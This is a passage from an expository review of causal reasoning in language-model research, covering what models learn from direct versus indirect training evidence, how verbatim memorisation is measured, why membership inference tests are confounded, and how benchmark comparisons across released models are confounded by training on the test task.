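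In the five cases with enough direct examples to test, removing 60,000 of them did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. This comparison is biased against direct evidence, because the researchers chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their influence. Whether an example counts as direct also depends on how one defines the pattern. One test checks whether a model prefers "this sketch" to "this sketches". The sentence "It is not positioned to compete with those products" counts as indirect evidence only because "products" is not on the test's list of nouns. Under a broader definition, it would be a direct example of agreement between "this" or "those" and a noun.

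Indirect evidence is not always enough. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Oba and colleagues added invented words to the training text. Models learned how to use a new word from sentences of the same form as the test, such as one where "loves herself" directly followed the word, but not from related sentences with more words in between. This is compatible with Misra and Mahowald's result, since their models already knew every word in "a beautiful five days" and lacked only the combination. Wei and colleagues likewise found that BERT could apply the agreement rule to new pairs of words but needed many examples of each verb.

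### When direct and indirect evidence agree

Examples of a pattern and the rest of the language often favour the same choice, so we can't tell which one a model relied on if it was trained on an intact corpus. For example, English speakers can say "gave the dog a bone" or "gave a bone to the dog", and they tend to put the shorter phrase first. Language models do the same, and they could have learned this from dative sentences like these or from a general tendency in English to put short phrases before long ones.

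Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, separated the two by changing the datives in an 88-million-word corpus. They then related each model's preference for the "gave the dog a bone" form to how long the recipient was compared with the thing given. Negative numbers mean that the model prefers to put the shorter phrase first:

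| Datives in the training data | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.43 | −0.174 |
| Each paired with its reordered version | −0.33 | −0.081 |
| All reordered | 0.03 | −0.012 |
| Removed | −0.24 | −0.048 |
| Removed with similar patterns | −0.22 | −0.056 |

Removing datives weakened the preference but did not eliminate it, and the size of the drop depends on the measure. The correlation remained at more than half its original size, but the slope, which measures how strongly the preference changes with length, fell to about 28% of its original value. Measured by the slope, most of the original preference depended on the direct examples.

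To find the source of the rest, Yao and colleagues removed datives and similar patterns, then rearranged the phrases in all the remaining sentences. The slope was −0.064 when short phrases came first, −0.017 when the order was random and 0.010 when long phrases came first. These corpora contained no datives except any that the search had missed, so the models must have learned the preference from other sentences.

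### Learning the form but not the meaning

A model can also learn where a phrase may appear without learning what it means. "I couldn't lift the blue crate, let alone the red crate" implies that the red crate is heavier. Unlike "and", "let alone" usually needs a negative such as "couldn't", can't join two full clauses, and can't appear in a sentence that begins "It is the blue crate let alone the red crate that...". BabyLM contains fewer than 300 examples of "let alone".

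Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Let Alone*, tested models trained on BabyLM with various sentences removed. An item counted as correct only if the model got it right with the colours in both orders, so chance was 25%:

| Sentences removed | Needs a negative (%) | Can't join clauses (%) | Can't follow "It is" (%) | Meaning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 88.1 | 96.5 | 4.9 |
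| "Let alone", "much less" and similar phrases | 91.9 | 97.6 | 93.7 | 9.3 |
| Those, plus "more than" and "less than" | 84.9 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 11.2 |
| Any with "let" | 71.8 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Any with "alone" | 85.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Any with "let" or "alone" | 62.9 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 6.4 |

The models kept most of their grammatical accuracy without any detected examples of "let alone", but lost nearly all of it on two of the tests if they had never seen one of the phrase's two words. They had apparently learned something useful from the words' ordinary uses.

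The scores on the grammatical tests probably overstate what the models had learned. A model trained on text without "let" or "alone" still got 62.9% on the first test, perhaps because "and" is itself slightly unusual after a negative. The researchers also included a sentence type that is grammatical with both "and" and "let alone" ("I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone you the red crate"), where a model should score about 25%. Models trained on the intact corpus scored 37.5%, and those trained without "let alone" and similar phrases scored 58.1%. Without direct examples, the models may have become more likely to reject unusual sentences with "let alone" in general, including acceptable ones. That would also explain why their accuracy on joining clauses rose.

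Language models can learn the meaning from text, despite the low scores on meaning. Those scores might instead suggest that 300 examples are too few. Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, point out that a blue crate and a red crate don't suggest a scale. They tested 36 models on sentences that had one, such as "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one." A few models with 400 million parameters or more got over 90% right on both form and meaning, where chance was 50%. Models trained on amounts of text comparable to BabyLM still failed on meaning.

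It is unclear whether the number of examples explains the difference. "Let alone" occurs just under 3,000 times per billion words or tokens both in BabyLM and in the training data of Pythia-12B, one of the best models in the test. Pythia's training data contains more examples because it contains more text of every kind, and Pythia is also a much larger model. Across the 36 models, model size predicted accuracy on meaning better than the amount of training data did, but this evidence is also observational. Separating the explanations would require training a large model on a large corpus with only 300 examples of "let alone".

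### Objections to the removal experiments

Searches for a pattern can miss instances, and a model might learn from those. Misra and Mahowald's search found 17 of the 18 instances in a set of hand-labelled sentences. To be cautious, they assumed that it had missed 300 in the whole corpus, and tested whether so few examples could teach a model a pattern. They changed 300 of the instances to an ungrammatical order, and the models became hardly any better at that order. Missed examples are therefore unlikely to explain the 47%, although a few examples might teach more when other sentences support the pattern, as they do for "a beautiful five days".

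Yao and colleagues found one missed dative in a sample of 4,000 sentences, estimated that 2,250 remained in the corpus, and added the same number of reordered datives to cancel them out. They call this estimate conservative, but finding one in 4,000 is also compatible with more than 10,000 missed datives. Missed direct examples could be a worse problem for Dai and colleagues, who did not check their indirect evidence by hand. Their method would tend to select such examples, because they would probably be influential.

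Removing sentences from a corpus also changes how often their other words and patterns appear. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) removed direct evidence for several patterns from corpora of 10 to 50 million words. They tested, among other things, whether models know that "Who do you want to laugh?" can't become "Who do you wanna laugh?". The original corpora contained no direct evidence for this rule, yet at 50 million words, transformers scored 84.9% with the removals and 75.2% without them. The researchers suggest that removing other questions made "wanna" more prominent among the remaining ones. With only three training runs per corpus, some of the gap may also be due to chance.

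The same experiment shows why a small effect from removing direct evidence can be uninformative. On questions such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?", transformers scored 53.8% without direct evidence and 54.1% with it, where chance is 50%. Neither group had learned much, so removing the evidence could not have lowered the score by much.

Removing random text, as Misra and Mahowald did, controls for the amount of text but not for its vocabulary. Removing "a few days" also removes examples of "days", and a model that has seen a word less often may do worse on any phrase containing it. Dai and colleagues' matched sentences are a better control because their words are about equally common, though not the same. The vocabulary problem mainly affects claims about which related patterns helped. It matters less for the finding that models can learn "a beautiful five days" without examples,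 since removing 0.02% of the utterances hardly changes the frequency of anything else.

Most of these models are also tiny by current standards and trained on 100 million words or fewer. Sindlinger and colleagues removed patterns from corpora of up to 5.6 billion tokens and found that the most influential training sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern. A single small model is enough to refute the claim that a transformer must see a construction to learn it. But the share of learning that comes from indirect evidence may well differ in larger models, which see far more examples of even the rarest patterns.

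## The assumption that reproduced text was memorised from the training data

A model can prefer "a beautiful five days" without having seen an example, because other English sentences support the pattern. Similarly, a model given the first half of a paragraph can write the second half word for word without having seen the paragraph in training. It may have continued an obvious pattern, or learned the wording from other texts that share most of it. A researcher who concludes from the match that the paragraph was in the training data and that the model memorised it may therefore be wrong.

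A verbatim completion is a model's exact reproduction of the rest of a passage when given its beginning. A member is a text that was in the training data, under a stated definition of what counts as the same text. Memorisation is the effect that training on a passage has on the model's prediction of it. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that checking a completion requires only the model and the passage, while measuring memorisation also requires the training data and a model retrained without the passage.

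### Memorisation as a difference

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, developed a practical way to estimate the effect for image classifiers. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted it to text. For a passage x,

memorisation of x = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x.

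A model's score is the share of a passage's tokens that it predicts correctly. If models trained with the passage get 90% of its tokens right and models trained without it get 30%, the passage's memorisation is the difference, 0.6.

For each of three corpora, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300, so the same 400 models could provide an estimate for every document. *TRAP* (2026) shows that two models, each trained on one half of a randomly divided corpus, are enough to give an unbiased but noisy estimate.

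A researcher who counts verbatim completions as memorisation measures only the first of the two averages. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) observe in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* that she implicitly assumes the model would have failed to reproduce the passage without training on it. This assumption is reasonable for a long and complex passage, but not for a short or predictable one.

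A competent model will complete a page that lists "10 x 1 = 10, 10 x 2 = 20" and so on, whether or not the page was in its training corpus. If the page was in the corpus, it is a member, but its memorisation is close to zero because the model would have completed it anyway.

A software licence with thousands of near-copies is a harder case. The model can complete it and may well have learned the wording from the corpus, but removing any one copy would change almost nothing, while removing all of them could change a great deal. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a document with ten near-copies would score low because a model trained without the document would still have at least one of the near-copies about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94).

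Their results fit this reasoning. A news item printed in capital letters scored 0.65, while a report on stock options that followed a common template scored 0.04. Among about 38,000 documents with at least one near-copy, memorisation correlated at −0.39 with the number of near-copies. Studies that count reproduced text find that memorisation increases with the number of copies. The two findings are compatible because having more copies of a text makes it easier to reproduce but also makes the model depend less on any one of them.

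A blog post that occurs once in the training data is a member under any definition, but a model will usually fail to complete it. Training on the post may still have made its wording slightly more probable. The failure therefore doesn't show that the post was absent from the training data or that it had no effect on the model.

### Deleting what a model can complete

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 of these 50-token sequences. The researchers deleted these sequences from the corpus, trained a new model from scratch and tested it on the same sequences.

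To delete a sequence, they had to decide what counted as a copy of it. Under the exact rule, they deleted only stretches that matched all 50 tokens. Under stricter rules, they deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a run of at least 20, 10 or 5 consecutive tokens with a completed sequence. The last four columns show the percentage of sequences that the retrained models still completed:

| Shared run needed for deletion | Tokens deleted (%) | 304M | 774M | 1.6B | 2.8B |
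|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact) | 0.05 | 47.9 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| 20 tokens | 0.6 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| 10 tokens | 1.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 5 tokens | 31 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The model still produced about 40% of the completions when exact copies had been deleted from its training data. These included the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which many web pages quote with small differences, and standard text from a website about surnames. The researchers randomly chose six sequences that had survived the three weaker rules and found near-copies of all six in the corpus.

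After the strictest deletion, most of the remaining completions were alphabets, times tables, repeated headings and similar patterns. One exception was a numbered list of US presidents with their terms of office, which the model might have assembled from other texts about presidents. Liu and colleagues considered none of the completions creative.

The strictest rule removed almost a third of the corpus, including a lot of unrelated text. But completions had already fallen to about 3% under the 10-token rule, which removed only 1.6% of the corpus. The loss of near-copies therefore explains most of the fall better than a general lack of data does. Chance may also account for some of the lost completions, because the researchers chose sequences that one model had completed, and another model trained on the same full corpus would probably miss a few.

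The experiment also shows why a claim about membership in the training data needs to define membership. A rule that requires 50 matching tokens misses texts that any reader would call copies, while requiring only five picks up a large amount of unrelated English.

Liu and colleagues then exploited this weakness. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens, such as part of a newspaper article about a sprinter, and created up to 2,000 altered versions of each. In some versions they replaced tokens at regular intervals with random ones, and in others they changed the case of letters. No version shared a long run of tokens with the original. After brief further training on these versions, models could often reproduce the original. Even a model with half a billion parameters reproduced one text exactly when half of the tokens in each version were random. The text was not a member of the training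 data by a definition based on shared runs, although the data clearly contained the information needed to write it.

### Passages that seem to need only one exposure

Some passages that a model completes appear to be very rare in its corpus, which suggests that it can memorise a passage after reading it once. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined this possibility with Pythia, a family of open models. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model could continue it correctly for 32 tokens. Of the sequences that Pythia-6.9B memorised in their sample, 94% occurred at least once per five million training examples. The researchers inspected the other 6% by hand and sorted them into four types:

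| Type | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Templates, usually with the variable details already in the prompt | 54 |
| Variants of other texts, with different spacing, punctuation or wording | 21 |
| Number sequences, repetitions and similar patterns | 17 |
| Combinations of common patterns | 8 |

For some sequences, the search had missed other versions and so undercounted how often the text appeared. For others, a checkpoint saved before the sequence appeared in training could already generate it. Testing an earlier checkpoint is an easy way to rule out memorisation, because a model cannot have memorised a passage it has not yet been trained on.

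A passage that a model memorised in one exposure might be hard to find by searching, so Huang and colleagues also ran an experiment. They chose passages from web pages published after the Pythia corpus was collected. Starting from a checkpoint at step 80,000, they inserted a passage into the first batch (the set of examples that the model processes before each adjustment) and continued training for 200 steps. Every ten steps, they measured the longest stretch of the passage that the model could reproduce.

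With 128 examples per batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced about 12 tokens at its best, averaged over 16 passages. When the researchers shuffled the tokens of the same passages, it reproduced about five. This gap suggests that the model predicted some of the 12 tokens from general patterns in English. The model reproduced less of the original passages when the batches were larger, and Pythia's own batches held 1,024 examples.

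The setup probably favoured memorisation, because the researchers restarted the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model in response to its errors. They note that a restart gives the first few batches an unusually large effect. They conclude that Pythia models smaller than 6.9 billion parameters are extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary passage verbatim after training on it once.

This may not hold for much larger models. In another experiment with repeated insertions, later checkpoints reproduced longer stretches than earlier ones after the same number of exposures. A model with 2.8 billion parameters reproduced longer stretches after 20 exposures than one with 160 million did after 40. How many times a text must occur before a model can complete it verbatim therefore depends on the model and on how far its training has progressed.

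### Estimating memorisation from a single training run

Retraining is expensive, so Lesci and colleagues estimate memorisation from the checkpoints of one model. They use difference-in-differences, a method from economics that compares how much two groups change over the same period. Here one group consists of passages that the model trains on at step g, and the other of held-out passages that it never trains on. Let Y(g, c) be the average log-probability of the first group at checkpoint c, and Y(held-out, c) that of the second. The estimate is

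[Y(g, c) − Y(g, g − 1)] − [Y(held-out, c) − Y(held-out, g − 1)].

The checkpoint g − 1 is the last one before the model trains on the passages. An invented example shows the calculation:

| Average log-probability | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages trained on at step g | −100 | −88 | +12 |
| Held-out passages | −104 | −95 | +9 |

The model improved by 9 on text it was not trained on, because it was getting better at English in general. Subtracting this from 12 leaves 3 as the effect of training on the passages, so that training made a typical passage about e³, or 20, times as probable. A researcher who compared only the later scores would have estimated the effect at 7, because the trained passages happened to be easier to predict from the start.

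The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without training on the passages, the model would have improved on them by the same average amount as on the held-out ones. This assumption is weaker than exchangeability, since it allows one group to be easier, but it can still be false. If the trained passages were so easy that they left little room for improvement, the model might have gained only 7 on them without that training. The true effect would then be 5, not 3. The researcher can compare the trends before step g, but she can't observe how much the model would have improved on the trained passages afterwards without training on them. The method also assumes that training on a passage has no effect before it happens, which is hard to dispute.

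König and colleagues raise another problem, interference, where changing one training item affects the outcome measured for another. All passages share the same model parameters, so training on one can change the model's predictions for the rest. Suppose the trained group includes a licence and the held-out group includes a near-copy of it. The model then improves on both, so subtracting one group's result from the other's removes part of the effect the researcher wanted to measure.

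Lesci and colleagues applied the method to eight Pythia models, using about 14,300 training passages, 2,000 held-out ones and checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Larger models memorised more strongly and for longer. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, showed no lasting memorisation. By the end of the first pass through the data, the memorisation estimates for many groups of passages no longer differed significantly from zero, and the estimates were highest for the groups seen most recently.

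The corpus had been deduplicated, so passages generally occurred the same number of times, yet these differences still arose. A passage that occurs once can have a clear effect or almost none, depending on when it appeared in training. But the estimates are averages over groups, so they don't show whether the model memorised any particular passage.

### Guessing what was in the training data

Many developers keep their training data secret. Authors who suspect that a company used their work may therefore try membership inference, guessing from a model's outputs whether a text was in its training data. The simplest test assumes that a model gives higher probabilities to text it was trained on. A variant called zlib also adjusts for how well a standard program compresses the text, because repetitive text is predictable whether or not the model was trained on it.

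Researchers usually measure a test's accuracy by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, suggest two reasons why membership inference tests perform poorly. First, a passage may leave little trace when a model is trained on a huge corpus only once. Experiments that use fine-tuning as a stand-in for pretraining tend to overstate this trace. Second, passages outside the training data share many phrases with passages in it, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

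Some tests nevertheless appeared to do well, but the texts used to evaluate them often differed in more than membership. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes its presumed members from Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and its non-members from articles written after 2023. An article that mentions an event in 2023 must be in the second group. It may also be less predictable to a language model because it contains unfamiliar names and events. Date is therefore a confounder, and a test could separate the groups perfectly without detecting any effect of training on particular articles.

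A simple check is to try to separate members from non-members without using the language model. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, did this for six test sets whose creators had guessed the members after the models were released. Using a classifier given only which words a text contains, they found strong differences between members and non-members in all six. Das and colleagues (2024), as described in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), found that classifiers with no access to the model outperformed published membership tests on several test sets.

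These results show that a high AUC on such a test set is no evidence that the published tests detect membership, although they may still detect something about it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) goes further, arguing that nobody can establish how well any membership test works in practice, including better ones invented later, without a proper sample of comparable texts that the model did not train on. The test's scores on those texts are needed to estimate how often it would lead to a false accusation against a developer.

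### Old and new versions of the same article

Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, proposed a test that needs only a model's written output. They give the model the first half of a text, ask for many continuations, and measure how much of the real second half is made up of word sequences that also appear in at least one continuation. On articles separated by date, the test reached an AUC of 0.84 for GPT-4.

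They also built a harder test set by pairing two versions of the same Wikipedia summaries, one from the end of 2016 and the other from 2024 or later, so that the topic stayed the same. GPT-4's AUC fell to 0.57, which suggests that much of the earlier success came from differences between the articles.

The fall probably exaggerates the role of those differences. A new version can repeat much of the old one, so the model may have trained on most of the text in a supposed non-member. Even a perfect detector of memorised wording would then have trouble separating the two. The result also varied by model. For LLaMA-65B, the output-based test had an AUC of 0.64 on both test sets, while the simple probability test fell from 0.74 to 0.57. Since OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, the researchers had to assume that it contained the old versions.

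### Matching and coin tosses

Researchers can identify members (texts the model was trained on) with certainty when the training data are open. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes members from the data that a model processed before a checkpoint and non-members from the data that came after. If the developer shuffled the corpus, the two groups should be alike on average, although a later document can still have near-copies among the earlier ones.

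In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) instead match members (texts in the training data) and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and text quality. They also reject any non-member if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences occur in the training data. A classifier given only the words in each text scores 0.50 on their test set, which is chance. The best of 18 membership tests had an average AUC of 0.68 across models from 1 to 32 billion parameters. When the researchers deliberately mismatched members and non-members, the AUC of some tests changed by as much as 0.42.

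The matched groups may still differ, because the filter selects non-members with unusually few familiar phrases. A classifier that ignores word order may not detect this difference, but such texts may be harder for a language model to predict. Some of the 0.68 could therefore reflect a difference in the texts rather than the effect of training on them.

Banaei and colleagues used random assignment instead. They paired documents of similar length, source and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to add to the training data of OLMo 2 1B. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's pretraining, replacing about 0.1% of the text with the 7,814 chosen documents. The counterfactual model was the developer's released model, which was trained on the same data in the same order apart from those replacements.

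For each document, they subtracted the counterfactual model's average log-probability per token from the new model's. Then, for each pair, they subtracted the left-out document's result from its partner's. The average difference was 0.0221 for 4,832 pairs of new documents inserted once, so training on a document made its tokens about 2% more probable on average.

The second subtraction was essential because scientific papers that the researchers never inserted gained 0.0421, more than the 0.0232 that insertion itself added for papers of this kind. The model had presumably learned the general features of such papers from the others that were inserted. Anyone who compared only the two models would have mistaken this gain for evidence that the papers never inserted were in the training data.

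Membership tests that used only the new model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance. Comparing the new model with the counterfactual model raised the AUC to 0.767. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, this test caught only 3.8% of members. In a collection of 10,000 documents with 100 members, it would flag about 4 members and 99 non-members. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of document caught 31.4% of members, but outsiders could not use it in this form because they have no exact counterfactual model.

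Repetition makes individual documents easier to detect. For scientific papers inserted up to 32 times, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of insertions, and the test detected most of the inserted papers once they had appeared between four and eight times. Combining evidence from several documents also helps. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. With a separately trained reference model, which an outsider could build if the developer published the data and the training recipe, the test needed 14 pairs to reach the same detection rate.

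An author with a dozen articles might therefore have better evidence than an author with one. But for each article she would need a comparable one that was certainly not in the model's training data. Those are hard to find after publication unless she prepared beforehand, for example by inserting randomly chosen marker texts into her articles and keeping others unpublished.

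## The assumption that published models differ only in the factor being studied

Banaei and colleagues could measure a document's effect on a model because their counterfactual model differed only in the inserted documents. To avoid the cost of training such a pair, many researchers treat each released model as one data point. They relate its size, training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it), design or release date to its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

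Comparing published models lets researchers study very large models and learn from many developers, who together have tried far more designs than one team could. But nobody assigned those designs at random, so a causal interpretation depends on exchangeability, here the assumption that the models' other differences are unrelated to the factor being studied.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that later generations of models solved a larger share of the tasks on all six of its benchmarks, with the largest effects on a mathematics test and a set of hacking challenges. This is a useful description of progress, but it does not show which changes helped, because a new generation includes every change that developers made since the last one.

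### Predicting one score from others

Compute is a poor common scale for models from different developers, because some models score much higher than others trained with the same amount. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used benchmark scores instead. They collected results for 77 base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to be assistants, from 21 families, such as the three sizes of Llama 2. Three summary scores, each a weighted combination of benchmark results, captured about 97% of the variation between models.

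If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's summary scores, its predicted accuracy on some other task is

accuracy = h × σ(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + a), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The researchers fit the weights w, the constant a and the ceiling h, which was usually 1. The function σ is an S-shaped curve. Accuracy rises from 2% at x = −4 to 12% at x = −2 and 50% at x = 0. Someone who tested only three models might think that an ability appeared suddenly, although x rose steadily. Within a family f, each summary score is roughly a straight-line function of the logarithm of compute, θ_f log C + ν_f. The constants θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently that family converts compute into test performance.

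Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the results of 30 larger models. These predictions were much more accurate than ones based on compute. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and found that the formulas also worked for models released afterwards, including Llama 3.1 405B.

None of this requires a causal assumption. The trouble starts when someone asks why one family is more efficient than another.

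### What else changes with the release date

Newer model families need less compute to reach a given score. Better architectures might explain this, but so might training data, which König and colleagues point out have changed over the same period. There is evidence that developers increasingly tune training data to benchmarks. Release date is then a confounder, because it affects both which architecture a developer uses and how closely the training data resemble the benchmark.

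To separate the two effects by regression, a researcher would need some old designs trained on test-like data and some new designs trained without it (the positivity requirement again). She would also need to know which models were trained on such data, but developers seldom publish enough about their training data to tell.

The benchmark itself may also change between the tests of two models. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-4's score on a benchmark of workplace tasks rose from 49% to 57% when the researchers corrected errors in the benchmark. Comparing GPT-4's old score with a newer model's score on the corrected version would overestimate the newer model's advantage by about eight points.

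*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) relates the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options instead of four, to their compute, developer and release period. In the regression, ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds of a correct answer, and release in the latest of three periods instead of the earliest adds 0.692. The later release is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. Mertens and colleagues call this effect of release period "shared algorithmic progress".

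However, the coefficient for the period includes the effect of every change between the periods that raised scores at a given level of compute. If half of the coefficient came from training on questions like those in the test, the factor for everything else would be √7.5, or about 2.7. The factor also depends on which models are included. The coefficients reported by Mertens and colleagues imply a factor of about 2 for 122 models from major developers and about 50 for the half of those models with the most compute, although both estimates are imprecise.

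### Giving every model the same preparation

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) tested this explanation with an intervention. They use "training on the test task" to mean using knowledge of a benchmark to shape the training data, for example by adding multiple-choice questions. They consider this legitimate, unlike training on the benchmark's own questions. They could not measure how much each developer had trained on the test task, so they tried to equalize it by fine-tuning every model (training it further) on the same data before testing it.

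They used 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K, a set of maths problems that take several steps. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, because around then developers' reports began to mention practices such as including instructions and their answers in pretraining. Moving the date by two months in either direction gave similar results. They modelled accuracy A as

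A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where C is compute, r is the accuracy expected from guessing, c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above r, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The gap between newer and older models with the same compute is θ.

Newer models initially outscored older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing them on MMLU, and on about 600,000 maths examples before testing them on GSM8K. After fine-tuning, neither gap differed significantly from zero, because the older models had gained much more than the newer ones, often rising from chance to well above it.

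This result is more precise for MMLU than for GSM8K. In a related analysis, the remaining advantage of newer models was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The GSM8K estimate is compatible with a real advantage of about 6 points, a third of the original gap.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created a gap deliberately by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the test task. The copies outperformed the originals by slightly more than the newer models had, and the lead disappeared when both groups received further fine-tuning. Training on the test task can therefore produce a gap of the observed size, but the experiment doesn't show that it did so in the released models.

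Comparing question formats provides evidence about the released models themselves. MMLU lists four lettered answers and asks for a letter. ARC and HellaSwag normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model's answer is the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage on these two benchmarks until the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered answers, which produced a gap roughly as large as the one on MMLU. When they put MMLU in the cloze format, its gap disappeared. The newer models' advantage apparently came from being better at choosing letters, not from greater knowledge. Memorised test questions are an unlikely explanation, since the gap changed with the format on all three benchmarks.

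Models trained on both English and Chinese scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 points higher on GSM8K than models trained mainly on English, but after the same fine-tuning adjustment there was no significant difference. Without the adjustment, a researcher might have concluded that Chinese text improves mathematical reasoning.

The adjustment narrowed the gap less on some harder benchmarks. It reduced the gap by only 19% on MMLU-Pro, to 2.4 points, and by 33% on the hardest problems in MATH, a maths benchmark. Both remaining gaps were significant. One reason may be that most of the fine-tuning questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro's have ten. When the researchers cut these to four, the gap after fine-tuning was 1.6 points and no longer significant. If training on the test task explained 19% of the period effect that Mertens and colleagues estimated on MMLU-Pro, their factor of 7.5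 would fall to about 5. This is a rough estimate because their models and method differ from those in this study, but it suggests that much of the progress on MMLU-Pro may have other causes.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if models score near chance up to some scale and then improve sharply. Among the older models, accuracy on MMLU began to rise at about 10²² training operations, the scale of Pythia-6.9B. After the models were fine-tuned on 64,000 examples, accuracy began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of Pythia-410M. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation, up from 63% before fine-tuning.

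Other researchers had attributed such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, in which a nearly correct answer counts as wrong. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the Brier score, which depends on the probabilities a model gives to the answers, and MMLU scores still improved sharply. In the cloze format, accuracy rose more smoothly even with all-or-nothing scoring. Much of the apparent jump in knowledge probably came from models becoming able to answer with a letter.

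*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses the same effect to predict the scale at which an ability will appear in models given only a few examples in the prompt. It bases the predictions on the results of fine-tuning models that are still too weak to show the ability.

### Tests on newer models

A weakness of fine-tuning as an adjustment is that the result can depend on the data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on a maths test varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

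They propose reinforcement learning (training with rewards) on the benchmark's own questions instead. They first train the model on one question with a known answer. The model then answers each remaining question many times and receives a reward when an answer matches its most common one, so training never uses the correct answers to these questions. To check that the model was not simply fitted to the questions it trained on, they trained models on half of a test and found nearly the same accuracy on the other half.

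Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that various teams had trained further to reason about maths. Those versions initially led the base model by an average of 27 points, but the method nearly eliminated that lead. The initial scores came from published papers, so some of the lead may reflect differences in how the teams ran the tests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a version trained on a stronger model's output, stayed ahead, which shows that the method does not erase every difference.

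Outside researchers can't do this with the leading commercial models, whose parameters are secret. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in a game engine, applies a weaker check to these models. It includes 46 tasks published in October 2025 and 38 added in April 2026. If exposure to the tasks helped newer models, they should have improved more on the tasks that had been public longer. Across nine pairs of older and newer models, the extra improvement on the older tasks averaged 0.7 points for Claude, 2.9 for GPT, −1.6 for GLM and −5.8 for Gemini. The overall interval was wide and included zero.

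This is weak evidence that exposure made no difference. Only the later tasks came with published solutions, so two kinds of exposure could have cancelled out. The check also can't detect training on game programming in general, which would help with both sets of tasks.

### Whether a model knows something or learns it quickly

König and colleagues call the fine-tuning approach powerful, but object that it changes the question from how pretraining affects a capability to how well a model adapts to the test. Suppose one model learned to solve word problems during pretraining, while another learned nothing about them but picks them up quickly. If both score 60% after fine-tuning on 600,000 maths examples, that doesn't show they were equally capable before. The fine-tuning may have taught the second model the maths itself as well as the form of the test.

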